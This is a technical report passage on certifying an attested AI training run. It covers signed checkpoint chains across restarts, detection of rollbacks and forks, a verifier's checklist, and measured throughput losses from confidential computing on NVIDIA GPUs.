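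Outside tools are the weakest part of the record. A model that learns to search the web receives pages from unattested servers, some of which the developer may control. The developer's own search service could return text that leads the model towards particular answers, and the record would show only that a reply arrived. The developer can avoid much of this risk by moving the tools into the attested cluster, for example by running code the model writes in a CVM and replacing the live web with a stored copy whose root is in the manifest. The certificate should name any tool that has to stay outside and give the number of rollouts that used it.

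## Linking restarts, checkpoints and final weights in one certificate

The hypothetical run has so far had no restarts, but in practice a server fails every few days and the developer restarts the job from a checkpoint. The host controls the storage that holds the checkpoint, so the job could resume from the wrong weights even if its records before and after the restart are flawless. The certificate therefore has to connect each stretch of training to the one before it, from the starting weights to the file that the developer releases.

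### How often long runs stop

Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Lablup, a company that runs GPU clusters, also analysed a smaller job that trained a model with 102 billion weights on 60 servers with eight B200s each. That job ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, although operators caused some of these stops. Newer Meta data in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) show that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions to a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, most often through the GPUs' memory.

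The last column of the table applies each rate to 128 servers over 90 days, assuming failures grow in proportion to the number of servers.

| Job | Reported rate | Expected in the hypothetical run |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 26 |
| Meta, Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 44 |
| Lablup's cluster, 480 GPUs | One abnormal stop every 56.2 hours | 82 |

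The verifier should therefore expect between 26 and 82 stops. Lablup's job used the same GPU as the hypothetical run, but it ran when the B200 was new and its software still had problems.

Some published failure counts are not comparable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance. The recovery system there kept training running 97% of the time, so most of those failures cannot have stopped a whole job for long. The manifest should define an interruption as any event after which the servers reload a checkpoint.

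One failure can also lead to several restarts. On Lablup's cluster, the software retried automatically about every 11 minutes. Twelve sequences of retries totaled 73 attempts, and only four of the sequences ended in a working job. Loading the checkpoint and the data took 33 minutes on average, and each abnormal stop erased 0.98 hours of training.

Engineers often choose the time between checkpoints with the formula T = √(2δM), where δ is how long a save pauses training and M is the average time between failures. With 26 to 82 failures in 90 days, M is 26 to 83 hours. If a save with hashing and encryption pauses the job for a minute, the best interval is 56 to 100 minutes, which includes the hypothetical run's hourly interval.

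### How state leaves the protected boundary

A checkpoint has to contain everything that affects the next training step. Salpekar and colleagues save the weights, the optimiser state and the data loader's position. A repeatable run also needs the step number and the state of the random-number generators. If the hypothetical program stores each weight and its two running averages at 4 bytes each, a checkpoint takes up 492 GB.

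The state leaves the servers and returns as follows.

1. Each GPU sends its part of the state over the encrypted link to the CVM's private memory.
2. The training program divides the state into pieces, hashes them there and combines the hashes into one root, as it does for the training data.
3. The program writes the pieces to storage. From then on, the host can read, change, delete or replace them.
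4. After a restart, each server checks the pieces it needs against the signed root before loading them, as it does with shards of training data.

The program must hash the state before writing it, because the host could otherwise change the file first.

At the speed Guo and colleagues measured, hashing 492 GB takes 5.6 minutes on one processor core, or about 11 seconds on 32. Every server in the hypothetical run holds a full copy of the model, so all 128 can compute the root and compare results before signing. Only one copy has to go to storage, and each server can write 3.8 GB of it.

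The root must cover the optimiser state as well as the weights. Many optimisers keep a running average of the gradients and retain 90% of it at each step. If someone adds Δ to the stored average, the weights are still correct at the restart. The following updates then contain an extra 0.9Δ, 0.81Δ, 0.73Δ and so on, or about 9Δ in total before the optimiser scales it, so the weights soon become wrong.

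Encrypting the checkpoint keeps the model secret and exposes changes, but it does not show how old the checkpoint is. Last month's file would still decrypt correctly and match a genuine signature.

### Signing each segment

Suppose each GPU in the hypothetical run processes 25,000 tokens per step. The 1,024 GPUs then process 25.6 million tokens per step, so the 6 trillion tokens take 234,375 steps. If 125 steps take an hour, hourly checkpoints divide the run into 1,875 segments. These take about 78 days, which leaves 12 of the assumed 90 days for restarts and repairs. In each segment, a server reads 25 million tokens, or one fifth of a shard.

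At the end of segment n, the servers produce a statement:

Xₙ = (M, n, a, H(Xₙ₋₁), Cₙ₋₁, Dₙ, Vₙ, Cₙ)

| Symbol | Content |
|---|---|
| M | Hash of the cluster manifest |
| n, a | Segment number, and the number of the attempt |
| H(Xₙ₋₁) | Hash of the statement for the previous segment |
| Cₙ₋₁ | Root of the checkpoint from which the segment started |
| Dₙ | The steps, the shards and the position in each shard, and any permitted change of settings |
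| Vₙ | Version of the roster, the list of servers taking part |
| Cₙ | Root of the checkpoint at the end |

Each of the 128 servers signs the statement with the key that the coordinator certified when it admitted the server. It should also include H(Xₙ) in the report-data field of its hourly CPU quote, so that the processor's own key covers the statement. A developer who copied the signing key out of a CVM would then still be unable to produce a complete record. This extra signature takes very little time. In tests by Guo and colleagues, AMD's security processor returned a signed report in less than 7 ms.

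The servers then send the statement to the log that the developer does not control. Segment n + 1 can start only from the checkpoint whose root matches Cₙ in the latest log entry. The first segment starts from C₀, the weights that the program generates from the master seed.

The program has to write the checkpoint, log the statement and wait for the log's confirmation before it starts the next segment. If the job crashes before the log has the statement, the servers go back one segment. Logging the statement before the checkpoint is safely stored would be worse, because a crash could leave the log pointing to a file that doesn't exist.

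### Three segments and a failed server

Suppose a GPU in server 57 stops responding during segment 802. The statements for segments 801 to 803 would look like this, with invented and shortened hashes.

| | 801 | 802, attempt 1 | 802, attempt 2 | 803 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 4be1 | 9c07 | 9c07 | d25a |
| Steps | 100,001–100,125 | 100,126–100,190 | 100,126–100,250 | 100,251–100,375 |
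| Part of each server's 161st shard | First fifth | Start of the second fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth |
| Roster version | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ending checkpoint | 9c07 | None | d25a | 71fe |

The failure comes after step 100,190, so the other 127 servers stop. They record the 65 steps completed since the last checkpoint and the error that ended the attempt. The coordinator admits a spare server and issues version 6 of the roster. All 128 servers load checkpoint 9c07, check its root and restart segment 802 from step 100,126. The second attempt reaches checkpoint d25a, which then becomes the starting checkpoint for segment 803.

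An auditor can follow the chain from 4be1 to 9c07, d25a and 71fe. Nothing in the chain builds on the failed attempt, but the attempt stays in the log with the reason for the restart.

The 65 repeated steps also provide a test, because if the run is deterministic, both attempts should produce exactly the same loss on every server at each step. Recording the loss takes only a few bytes. A difference could mean that the broken GPU was giving wrong results before it failed, or that something changed between the attempts. When repeated steps always match, a developer also gains nothing by crashing the job in the hope of a better result.

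Very large clusters can recover from a fault without reloading state from storage. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, and that a full restart at that scale takes about 10 minutes. In their system, only the group of servers with the fault restarts. It copies the current state from a healthy group and contributes a gradient of zero until it has caught up, while the other groups keep training. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised the share of useful training time from 44% to 80%.

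Copying state from an attested neighbour helps the certificate because the state never reaches the host's storage. But the amount of data in each step then varies, and a zero gradient from a recovering group looks the same as a suppressed contribution, so the statement would have to name the groups that contributed to each step. The hypothetical run stops only once every one to four days, so it can keep the simpler rule of exactly 128 servers.

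### Going back to an old checkpoint

*The Forking Way* (2024) describes how a host can use a rollback to deceive a program that saves its state to disk. The program starts in state s₀, receives input i₁ and moves to s₁ = f(s₀, i₁). The host then shuts it down and restarts it with the old file for s₀. When the program receives the next input, i₂, it moves to f(s₀, i₂), as if i₁ had never arrived.

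In a training run, i₁ would be a stretch of data. The developer could not skip it, because the checkpoint contains the loader's position and the program would read the same data again. But the developer could undo the training on a stretch that went badly, repeat it many times with other permitted learning rates, and keep the result it liked best.

The restarted program cannot detect the rollback on its own because it lost the contents of its memory. It needs a record that survives the restart and that the host cannot reset, such as a counter that can only increase. The program increments the counter with every checkpoint and stores the new value in the checkpoint file. If the counter is at 801 and the file contains 700, the program stops.

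The log is better than the counter for this purpose because it holds the checkpoint's root as well as its number. If the host supplied a different checkpoint with the right number, only the root would reveal the substitution.

### Two runs from one checkpoint

A fork is harder to detect. Suppose the developer starts two copies of the job from the segment 1,000 checkpoint, one with a lower learning rate. Each copy produces 875 more segments, and every hash in each chain matches. If each copy has its own counter, both counters rise from 1,000 to 1,875 without a gap. The developer can then show the verifier only the better model.

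*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with a malicious server that can run several copies of a protected program and let different clients talk to different copies. The clients cannot discover this unless they communicate with one another.

If two copies of the hypothetical run continue from segment 1,000, both have to enter a segment 1,001 containing its hash in the shared log, which should accept only one completed successor to each entry. *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) proposes stopping such attacks earlier by limiting who can start a copy of the program. The coordinator and the roster have this effect, because a second copy running at the same time would need another 128 servers and the roster lists only a few spares.

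The log's operator could still help the developer by showing the servers one history and the verifier another. The verifier should therefore get the log's latest signed root directly from the operator and compare it with the roots that the servers recorded during the run.

None of this prevents the developer from copying a checkpoint to ordinary machines and training it further. The result could not return to the attested run, because no accepted statement would lead to it. But the developer could use the trial to choose among the permitted settings for the real run. Encrypting checkpoints with a key that only attested servers receive would prevent such trials.

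### When going back is justified

Silent data corruption occurs when a faulty chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's training interruptions to it, and that Google estimated it happened every week or two while Gemini was training. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions with numerical problems to seven servers, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

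Signatures do not reveal such an error, because a genuine chip was running the approved program. As with tampering on NVLink, comparing the 128 roots at the next checkpoint would expose a change to one server's copy of the weights, but not a change to a gradient before the all-reduce.

When the developer discovers a problem, the last good checkpoint may be dozens of segments back. The rules must allow a return to it, but with more formality than an ordinary restart. They could require the developer to log the target checkpoint, the reason and the evidence, and the verifier to sign the entry if the job goes back more than three segments. Salpekar and colleagues run identical training steps on different servers and compare the resulting checkpoints to find the faulty machine, and a result of this kind would be good evidence. The abandoned segments should remain in the log with their original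 signatures.

### From the last checkpoint to the released file

The last segment ends with the root C₁₈₇₅, but the file that people download will not have this root because the developer leaves out the optimiser state, converts each weight from 4 bytes to 2, and repackages the weights in a common file format. The 492 GB checkpoint becomes an 82 GB release.

A conversion program in an attested CVM can link the final checkpoint to the released weights. It checks the checkpoint against C₁₈₇₅, converts the weights and signs a record containing C₁₈₇₅, its own measurement and the hash of the new file. If the release consists of several files, the record should contain a hash of the ordered list of file names and contents. A compressed version for smaller computers needs its own record, as does a model that averages several checkpoints. Further training after the run, such as teaching the model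 to follow instructions, needs its own chain of segments, starting from C₁₈₇₅.

The tree under each checkpoint should keep the weights and the optimiser state in separate branches. The developer can then give an auditor the final weights and the root hash of the optimiser-state branch, and the auditor can recompute C₁₈₇₅ without receiving the 328 GB of optimiser state.

The CVM calculates all these hashes after the GPUs hand over the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that each chip could sign a snapshot or a hash of the weights in its own memory. This would reduce reliance on the driver and the CVM. The paper estimates that this would take one to five years to achieve.

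### What researchers have built

Three published systems produce parts of such a certificate. They differ mainly in whether they used GPUs and more than one machine.

| | Laminator, by Duddu and colleagues | ExclaveFL, by Guo and colleagues | Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One Intel server with SGX | AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines in Azure | Intel processors with TDX |
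| GPUs | None | One H100 in each of four CVMs for the language models | No GPU attestation |
| Several machines | No | Yes, with one exchange of updates per round | No |
| Training tested | Six small models, up to 14.7 million weights | Six models, up to GPT-2 with 124 million weights | Fine-tuning of BERT and a search-ranking model |
| Signed records | One when training ends | One for each operation | One for each stage |
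| Added time | At most 0.32% | Less than 12% lower throughput | Under 8%, in preliminary tests |

The percentages have different baselines. Duddu and colleagues compared their program with the same training already running inside a TEE, so the 0.32% covers only hashing and signing. That figure comes from an 11-second job. Their longest job trained a text classifier for 59 hours, and the proof added about 0.12 seconds. These results suggest that signing adds almost no time, but they exclude the overhead of running inside a TEE, and the tests did not involve encrypted traffic to a GPU. Duddu and colleagues planned to add support for the H100.

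Guo and colleagues compared ExclaveFL with ordinary virtual machines, so the overhead they measured includes that of the protection itself. Four participants trained GPT-2 for ten rounds in 11,897 seconds, against 10,721 seconds without protection. Of the additional 1,176 seconds, 697 went on coordinating the machines and moving data between them, and 272 on training. Signing a record took 4 ms. The participants exchanged updates only once per round, so the test gives little indication of the hypothetical run's communication overhead.

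Atlas comes closest to the chain described here. Each record contains the hashes of the earlier records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through its checkpoints to the dataset. Atlas stores the records in a modified version of Rekor, an open-source append-only log. Before a stage uses a file, Atlas checks the signatures on the file's record, compares the file's hash with the expected one, examines how the previous stage ran, and follows the chain back as far as the verifier requires.

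Liu and Sharma also cite a 2026 formal sketch of training certification with dedicated hardware. For the hypothetical run, the developer would have to combine Atlas's chain with ExclaveFL's attested GPUs and add support for synchronised training and restarts.

### What the finished certificate contains

The training certificate should be a short document backed by a large archive. It contains the hash of the released files, the claim in words, the manifest, the final statement X₁₈₇₅ and the log's signed root. It also names the people who reviewed the software and states that it does not cover training outside the attested run.

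The archive contains everything needed to check the document. With one attestation per segment, it holds 240,000 CPU quotes and 1.92 million GPU reports, along with the certificates and reference values that were valid at the time. It also holds all 1,875 signed segment statements, every version of the roster, and records of the failed attempts, any rollbacks and the final conversion.

### Checking a certificate, in order

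The verifier should begin with the released file, because a perfect chain is useless if it leads to another model.

1. **The file.** Download the released weights, hash them and compare the result with the certificate.
2. **The manifest.** Check its signatures, and confirm that it contains the image, configuration and data root that the reviewers approved.
3. **The log.** Get the latest signed root from the log's operator. Request every entry for this run and compare the entries with the archive, including failed attempts.
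4. **The conversion.** Confirm that an approved program converted checkpoint C₁₈₇₅ into the released file.
5. **The chain.** Check that each segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the one before. The steps should run from 1 to 234,375, with no gap and with repeats only after a recorded restart.
6. **The starting weights.** Generate them again from the master seed and compare the result with C₀. This is much easier if the training program generates them on the CPU, because GPUs from different makers draw different random numbers.
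7. **The data.** Recompute the reading order from the seed and compare it with the shards listed in each statement.
8. **The servers.** Check that all 128 listed servers signed each segment, and repeat the per-server checks on their quotes and reports.
9. **The exceptions.** Read the explanation for every restart, rollback, replaced server and changed setting.
10. **A sample.** Choose some segments at random and have a trusted data centre run them again.

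Software can do most of this. Checking the 240,000 signatures on the segment statements would take less than a minute at the speed of Guo and colleagues' auditor. Checking the GPU reports would take longer, so the verifier should work through them during the run. That way, a problem in the first week can also be found before the model is ready for release.

The last check takes a lot of computation but does not depend on the servers' signing keys. *OVIG* (2026) considers hardware attestation important but incomplete, because protected AI workloads can still be attacked through the processor or the host, and says that replay gives more direct evidence. It also warns that many replay methods reduce a whole interval to a single distance between two endpoints. Because of rounding differences, a replay would be most useful if the developer had made the run deterministic and the trusted data centre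 used the same GPU model.

Replaying 20 of the 1,875 segments would take about 1% of the original run's compute. If the developer had falsified 100 segments, there would be about a 67% chance that the sample included at least one of them. Keeping all 1,875 checkpoints for these replays would take 922 TB of storage. If the verifier instead chose segments once a day, after their statements were in the log, the developer would have to keep only about 12 TB until each day's choice.

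### Signs of a defective certificate

| Sign | Possible explanation | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| A segment starts from a checkpoint that no earlier segment produced | Someone changed or replaced the state between segments | Reject everything from that point on |
| Steps are missing, or their total is not 234,375 | Lost records, or training that the developer left out | Look for the missing entries in the log, and reject the chain if they are not there |
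| Two completed statements for one segment | A fork, or a rollback without an entry | Ask for both branches, and reject the certificate if the developer cannot explain them |
| A long pause with no recorded failure | A power cut, or other work on the same machines | Ask the operator for maintenance and power records |
| Many more than 82 restarts, or restarts that tend to follow a rise in the loss | Poor hardware, or repeated attempts at a better result | Compare the losses in the repeated steps |
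| Fewer than 128 signatures on a segment | A server that failed during signing, or a changed group | Reject the segment unless the job repeated it |
| The chain is complete, but the released file has another hash | The developer converted or changed the weights after signing | Accept no claim about this file until a record connects it to the chain |

The verifier cannot expect a hardware error code for every restart. On Lablup's cluster, only 10 of 17 recorded failures had a code from the GPU driver. Others involved servers that had become unreachable or slow, and a dishonest developer could easily claim either problem. A single restart without an error code is weak evidence of cheating, but the verifier should look more closely if most restarts lack one.

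Conversion of the file after signing is usually the easiest defect to repair. The developer gives the auditor the unconverted final weights and the conversion program. The auditor checks the weights against C₁₈₇₅, repeats the conversion and compares the hashes. Changing 41 billion numbers from 4 bytes to 2 takes minutes and should give the same bits on any computer that follows the same rounding rule. If the hashes still differ, the developer has done something else to the weights.

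## Estimating the loss of throughput

An attested run takes longer than an ordinary one. Most of the extra time comes from the protected mode, in which the hardware encrypts data that ordinary servers send unencrypted. Hashing and signing add very little.

Published training measurements range from a 10% loss of throughput to a step that takes 82 times as long. The results vary mainly with how the researchers encrypted the traffic between GPUs and how much computation each GPU did between exchanges. All the tests ran inside a single server, so traffic between servers needs a separate estimate.

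### Encryption in software

As of January 2025, NVIDIA had not released a driver that let several protected GPUs train together inside one CVM. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote their own encryption routines, ran them on the GPUs' ordinary computing cores, and added them to training jobs on two, four and eight GPUs.

They also worked out how much encryption a training step needs. A ring all-reduce over n GPUs takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and in each one a GPU encrypts the chunk it sends and decrypts the chunk it receives. That makes 4(n − 1) operations. PyTorch, the training software they used, doesn't wait for the whole gradient before it starts an all-reduce. It starts one whenever it has collected a batch of gradient values, so that communication overlaps with computation. If it starts k of them per step, each GPU performs

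4k(n − 1)

cryptographic operations per step. For ResNet-50, a small image model, k is 5, so each of four GPUs performs 60. For GPT-2 XL, a language model whose gradient takes up about 6 GB, k is 142, and the count rises to 1,704.

On four GPUs, a training step took 3.29 times as long for ResNet-50 and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, and the average over six models was 8.68 times. On eight GPUs, the average rose to about 16 times, and GPT-2 XL took 81.8 times as long.

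The number of encryption and decryption operations grows with the number of GPUs, but the amount of data each GPU processes hardly does. Each chunk is 1/n of the gradient, so a GPU encrypts and decrypts a total of 4(n − 1)/n times the gradient's size, always less than four times. The slowdown therefore grew because each operation had a large fixed time overhead. In these tests, securing a 123 MB transfer took only 8% longer than securing a 44 MB one.

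This suggests sending fewer, larger batches. When Lee and colleagues raised PyTorch's batch setting to 400 MB, the number of transfers per step fell from 145 to 9. Each transfer took 1.6 times as long to encrypt, but total encryption time fell by 90%. At 800 MB it rose again because the routines could no longer process the data in parallel. With the best setting, GPT-2 XL still took 1.62 times as long on two GPUs as it did without confidential computing, and 3.03 times as long on four. The four-GPU figure is doubtful because the paper also states that the change made that run 7.31 times faster, which would reduce the original 41.6-fold slowdown only to 5.7-fold.

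These multiples do not apply to the hypothetical run. The encryption routines competed with training for the GPU's cores, whereas Blackwell GPUs have dedicated encryption circuits. Limited memory also meant that GPT-2 XL processed only one example per GPU in each step, so there was little computation relative to the time spent exchanging 6 GB of gradients. Lee and colleagues checked their routines against a real protected H100, and the running times agreed to within 1.3% on average for language models and 16% for image models. With a single GPU, however, they could not test encryption between GPUs. The operation count is still useful, because any ring all-reduce with encrypted links has to do the same work.

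### Encryption in hardware

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the test closest to the hypothetical run. Khan, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran each training job with and without protection on the same server and disks. Their company has a commercial interest in showing that protection reduces throughput only slightly.

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) published results from two servers, one with eight H200s and one with eight B300s. They work for Tinfoil, which runs AI models in protected hardware. Their training figures come from one run in each mode.

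Confidential.ai reports the percentage increase in step time, while Tinfoil reports the percentage drop in throughput. A step that takes 25% longer lowers throughput by 20%. The table gives both measures, calculated from the published figures.

| Training job | GPUs | Step takes longer by | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, bf16 | 8 B200 | 13% (13.95 s to 15.8 s) | 12% |
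| The same model, FP8 | 8 B200 | 24% (14.5 s to 18.0 s) | 19% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8 B200 | 11% (2.16 s to 2.40 s) | 10% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 | 27% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 31B, small added set of weights | 8 H200 | 48% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, small added set of weights | 8 B300 | 42% | 30% |

The formats bf16 and FP8 store numbers in 16 and 8 bits. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights.

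The Confidential.ai team's summary puts the overhead for training at 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 24% they measured for FP8. One of their tables marks the range as applying to bf16, but their advice on how much overhead to plan for in training does not. They attribute the FP8 result to a shorter step, in which communication takes up a larger share of the time. But in their own measurements the FP8 step was longer even without protection, at 14.5 seconds compared with 13.95 for bf16. The 24% overhead is real but lacks a good explanation, and the hypothetical developer should use bf16.

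Tinfoil measured larger losses for jobs that update only a small added set of weights, which do less computation per step but still send most of the same commands and messages. The hypothetical run trains all its weights, so Tinfoil's losses of 18% and 21% apply to it. These are still well above Confidential.ai's 12% for bf16. The two teams used different models, GPUs and training software, and neither tested enough combinations to show which of these caused the difference. For planning, a loss of 12 to 21% inside each server seems a reasonable assumption.

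### Where the time goes

Confidential computing reduces throughput when data or commands leave the GPU, but it barely slows the GPU's own arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a B300 multiplied matrices at 1,574 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second) without protection and 1,570 with it. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that never involved the CPU took 0.1% longer with protection.

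**Exchanges between GPUs.** On four B200s, the Confidential.ai team measured an all-reduce speed of 185 GB/s without NVLink encryption and 156 GB/s with it. This is a 16% loss, though they describe it as 10%. The all-to-all exchange used by mixture-of-experts models slowed from 149 to 130 GB/s, a 13% loss that they also list as 10%. Short messages slowed more, with the typical delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

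They attribute the whole loss of training throughput to encrypted exchanges, but the drop in exchange speed is too small to explain it. An all-reduce at 156 GB/s takes 19% longer than one at 185 GB/s. All-reduces would therefore have to fill about 71% of the unprotected step to make the bf16 step 13% longer, and an impossible 130% to make the FP8 step 24% longer. Even if the GPUs did nothing but exchange data, the largest NVLink slowdown in their tests, about 22%, would fall short of 24%, so something else must contribute.

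Tinfoil's tests point to two possible causes of the lost throughput. Verma and Drean found that every exchange between protected GPUs had an extra fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds on the B300 and 9 to 13 microseconds on the H200, where NVLink traffic is not encrypted. They suspect the delay comes from the GPU's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect. The H200 server still lost 18% of its training throughput, so NVLink encryption cannot be the only major cause. The other possible cause affects only Blackwell. In ordinary mode, the NVSwitch chips can add up gradients as they pass through. Protected Blackwell GPUs don't let the switches read their data, so the GPUs must add up the gradients themselves.

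**Commands to the GPU.** The CPU tells the GPU to run each small program, or kernel, with a separate command. On one B200, protection increased the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, and to about 31 microseconds with all eight GPUs in use. Verma and Drean measured a similar increase on the B300, from 7.4 to 26 microseconds, and a smaller one on the H200.

Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a fixed sequence of commands as a graph and starting it with a single command. The Confidential.ai team tested this with an artificial program that imitated a language model generating text and issued about 181 commands per step. Protection increased the step time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds when the program sent the commands one by one, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when it replayed them as a graph.

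A training step lasts thousands of times longer, so the same commands matter less. At 31 microseconds each, about 60,000 commands would account for the 1.85 seconds that protection added to the bf16 step, if the GPU sat idle while it waited. A 14-second step could contain that many, but the team did not publish a count.

**Transfers between the CPU and GPU** slow down more than those on any other path. Confidential.ai measured about 52 GB/s without protection. With protection, one of its tests reached about 10 GB/s and another only 3.5 GB/s, a difference it does not explain. Tinfoil measured 4 to 11 GB/s for the usual fast copying method, and Yin and Wang measured about 11 GB/s.

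Each GPU's encrypted session uses only one processor core at a time, so adding threads doesn't help. Yin and Wang, of the confidential computing company Phala, got around this by copying data from several separate programs at once, each with its own connection to the GPU. They reached 34 GB/s into the GPU and 40 GB/s out of it. They also found that copies meant to run in the background hold up the program that starts them. This could affect gradient transfers, because training software relies on background copies to move data while it computes.

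### What tests of finished models add

Most published tests measure inference, in which a finished model answers questions. They help identify the causes of lost throughput, but their percentages should not go into a training budget.

Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, made one H100 switch repeatedly between language models. The GPU handled 45 to 70% more requests without protection, mainly because loading each model with protection on required encrypting and decrypting so much data. A training job that kept moving large amounts of data through the CPU would have the same problem. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also identifies encrypted transfers and slower commands as the main reasons a protected H100 is slower.

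*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found that an unprotected H100 was 11.5 to 20.2% faster than a protected one with a fixed number of requests in progress. The study did not time the separate parts of the system, so its results do not identify a cause.

The loss can depend heavily on software. The Confidential.ai team measured a 34 to 39% loss of throughput on a protected B200 running standard software, which stopped after every token to copy the result back to the CPU. With modified software and a different model, the typical loss was about 1%. Training does not copy back a token at every step, so it avoids this particular delay.

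Confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5% in NVIDIA's own inference test on eight B300s with modified software. NVIDIA attributes the loss to command submission and the bandwidth between CPU and GPU, and gives no training figures. It advertises "near-unencrypted performance" for the Vera Rubin rack but published no measurement with the claim.

### Training time inside the servers

The hypothetical model has the same number of weights as the dense model in Confidential.ai's test, so the developer can apply that result directly. The team reports 627 TFLOPS without protection and 550 with it, but doesn't say whether these figures are for one GPU or all eight.

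The B200 figure of 627 TFLOPS is almost certainly for one GPU. Yin and Wang's B300, a slightly newer chip, reached 1,574 TFLOPS in bf16 when it did nothing but multiply matrices. A single B200 at 627 TFLOPS would reach about 40% of that, which is plausible for real training. If eight GPUs shared the 627, each would reach only 78, or 5%. The test also recorded a power draw of 960 watts, far too little for eight busy GPUs.

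Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two on the way forward and four on the way back. The total for the run is

6 × 41 billion weights × 6 trillion tokens ≈ 1.48 × 10²⁴ operations

Dividing this by the speed of 1,024 GPUs gives the training time, assuming for now that servers exchange gradients instantly.

| Format | Without protection | With protection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
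| bf16 | 26.6 days | 30.3 days | 3.7 days |
| FP8 | 27.8 days | 34.8 days | 7.0 days |

For bf16, the extra 3.7 days use about 91,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times as many as the whole Open-1B run used. If the hypothetical servers lost 21% of their throughput, as Tinfoil's B300 server did, the run would take 33.7 days.

### Traffic between the servers

Neither Lee and colleagues nor the Confidential.ai team measured traffic between servers, so the figures below are estimates. Lee and colleagues expected the CPU's encryption to become the main bottleneck once a job ran on more than one server.

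Gradients have to pass through the CPU on their way to another server, and in every step each GPU sends about 20.3 GB this way and receives the same amount. Each chunk needs three encryptions and three decryptions on this route, so the number of operations for one all-reduce rises from 4(n − 1) to 12(n − 1), or from 508 to 1,524 for n = 128.

The time depends on whether the path runs at 3.5 or 10 GB/s and whether data can travel in both directions at full speed at once. The published tests leave both questions open. The two directions may have to share a core, since each GPU's session uses only one. The table multiplies each result by the run's 234,375 steps. For comparison, it assumes that an unprotected GPU could send 50 GB/s through its own network card.

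| Path between GPU and CPU | Seconds per step | Days over the run |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, 50 GB/s over the network | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Several connections per GPU, as in Yin and Wang's test, one direction at a time | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 GB/s in both directions at once | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 10 GB/s, shared between directions | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| 3.5 GB/s in both directions at once | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| 3.5 GB/s, shared between directions | 11.6 | 31.5 |

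Adding the bf16 training time gives 27.7 days for the unprotected run. At the measured speeds of 3.5 to 10 GB/s, the protected run would take between 36 and 62 days, or 1.3 to 2.2 times as long. With several connections per GPU, it might take 33 days. Protecting the traffic between servers could therefore add far more time than protection adds inside them.

The estimate assumes that the GPUs stop computing while they exchange gradients. Ordinary training software does both at once, and Lee and colleagues found that the exchanges then took up at most 2.6% of GPT-2 XL's unprotected training step. A protected run could also save some time this way, but probably less than an unprotected run because of the problems with background copies.

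On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the encryption of gradients sent over the network. Each server would have to encrypt or decrypt about 325 GB per step. The Confidential.ai team give 13.9 GB/s as the limit for one core. At that rate, the work would take 23 seconds of processor time, or 0.7 seconds if the program spread it evenly over 32 cores.

Smaller blocks would reduce throughput further. The 80 MB blocks in this example are large enough to reach the path's full speed. If the software instead started an all-reduce for every 44 MB of gradients, as in Lee and colleagues' default setting, each block would shrink to 0.34 MB. In Confidential.ai's tests, the path carried 4.9 GB/s for 256 KB transfers and 7.2 GB/s for 1 MB transfers. The developer should therefore collect as much of the gradient as memory allows before each all-reduce.

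Doubling the number of tokens per step would halve the number of exchanges, and therefore the number of days in the table. But it would also change how the model learns, so the developer should test it on a small model first.

Other traffic through the CPU is small by comparison. Each GPU needs only about 100 KB of tokens per step. It also sends 61.5 GB to the CVM per checkpoint, which takes 6 seconds at 10 GB/s or 18 seconds at 3.5 GB/s. Over 1,875 checkpoints, that adds 3 to 9 hours.

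The hourly segments of 125 steps assumed earlier allow 28.8 seconds per step. Adding the time in the slowest row of the table to 11.2 seconds of protected computation gives 22.8 seconds. The earlier schedule of 78 days should therefore hold, though only because it already included slack.

### Measuring the loss before the run

A range of 36 to 62 days is too wide for a budget, so the developer should measure the loss on its own servers. It should run the same job with and without protection, on the same machines and software, and report the time per step for each.

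Two problems with protected GPUs can distort such a test. The Confidential.ai team found that earlier programs can leave a GPU in a bad state. One of its early runs showed a 16% loss on a job that actually lost 2%, so the team now restarts the system before each measurement. Protected mode also restricts the standard CUDA timer, which can return negative times, so the developer should time whole steps with an ordinary clock.

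The developer should also roughly double the exchange time measured on two servers before applying it to the full cluster. In a ring of two, each GPU sends 10.25 GB per step, about half as much as in a ring of 128.

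## Deciding how far to trust the chip vendor and the owner of the machines

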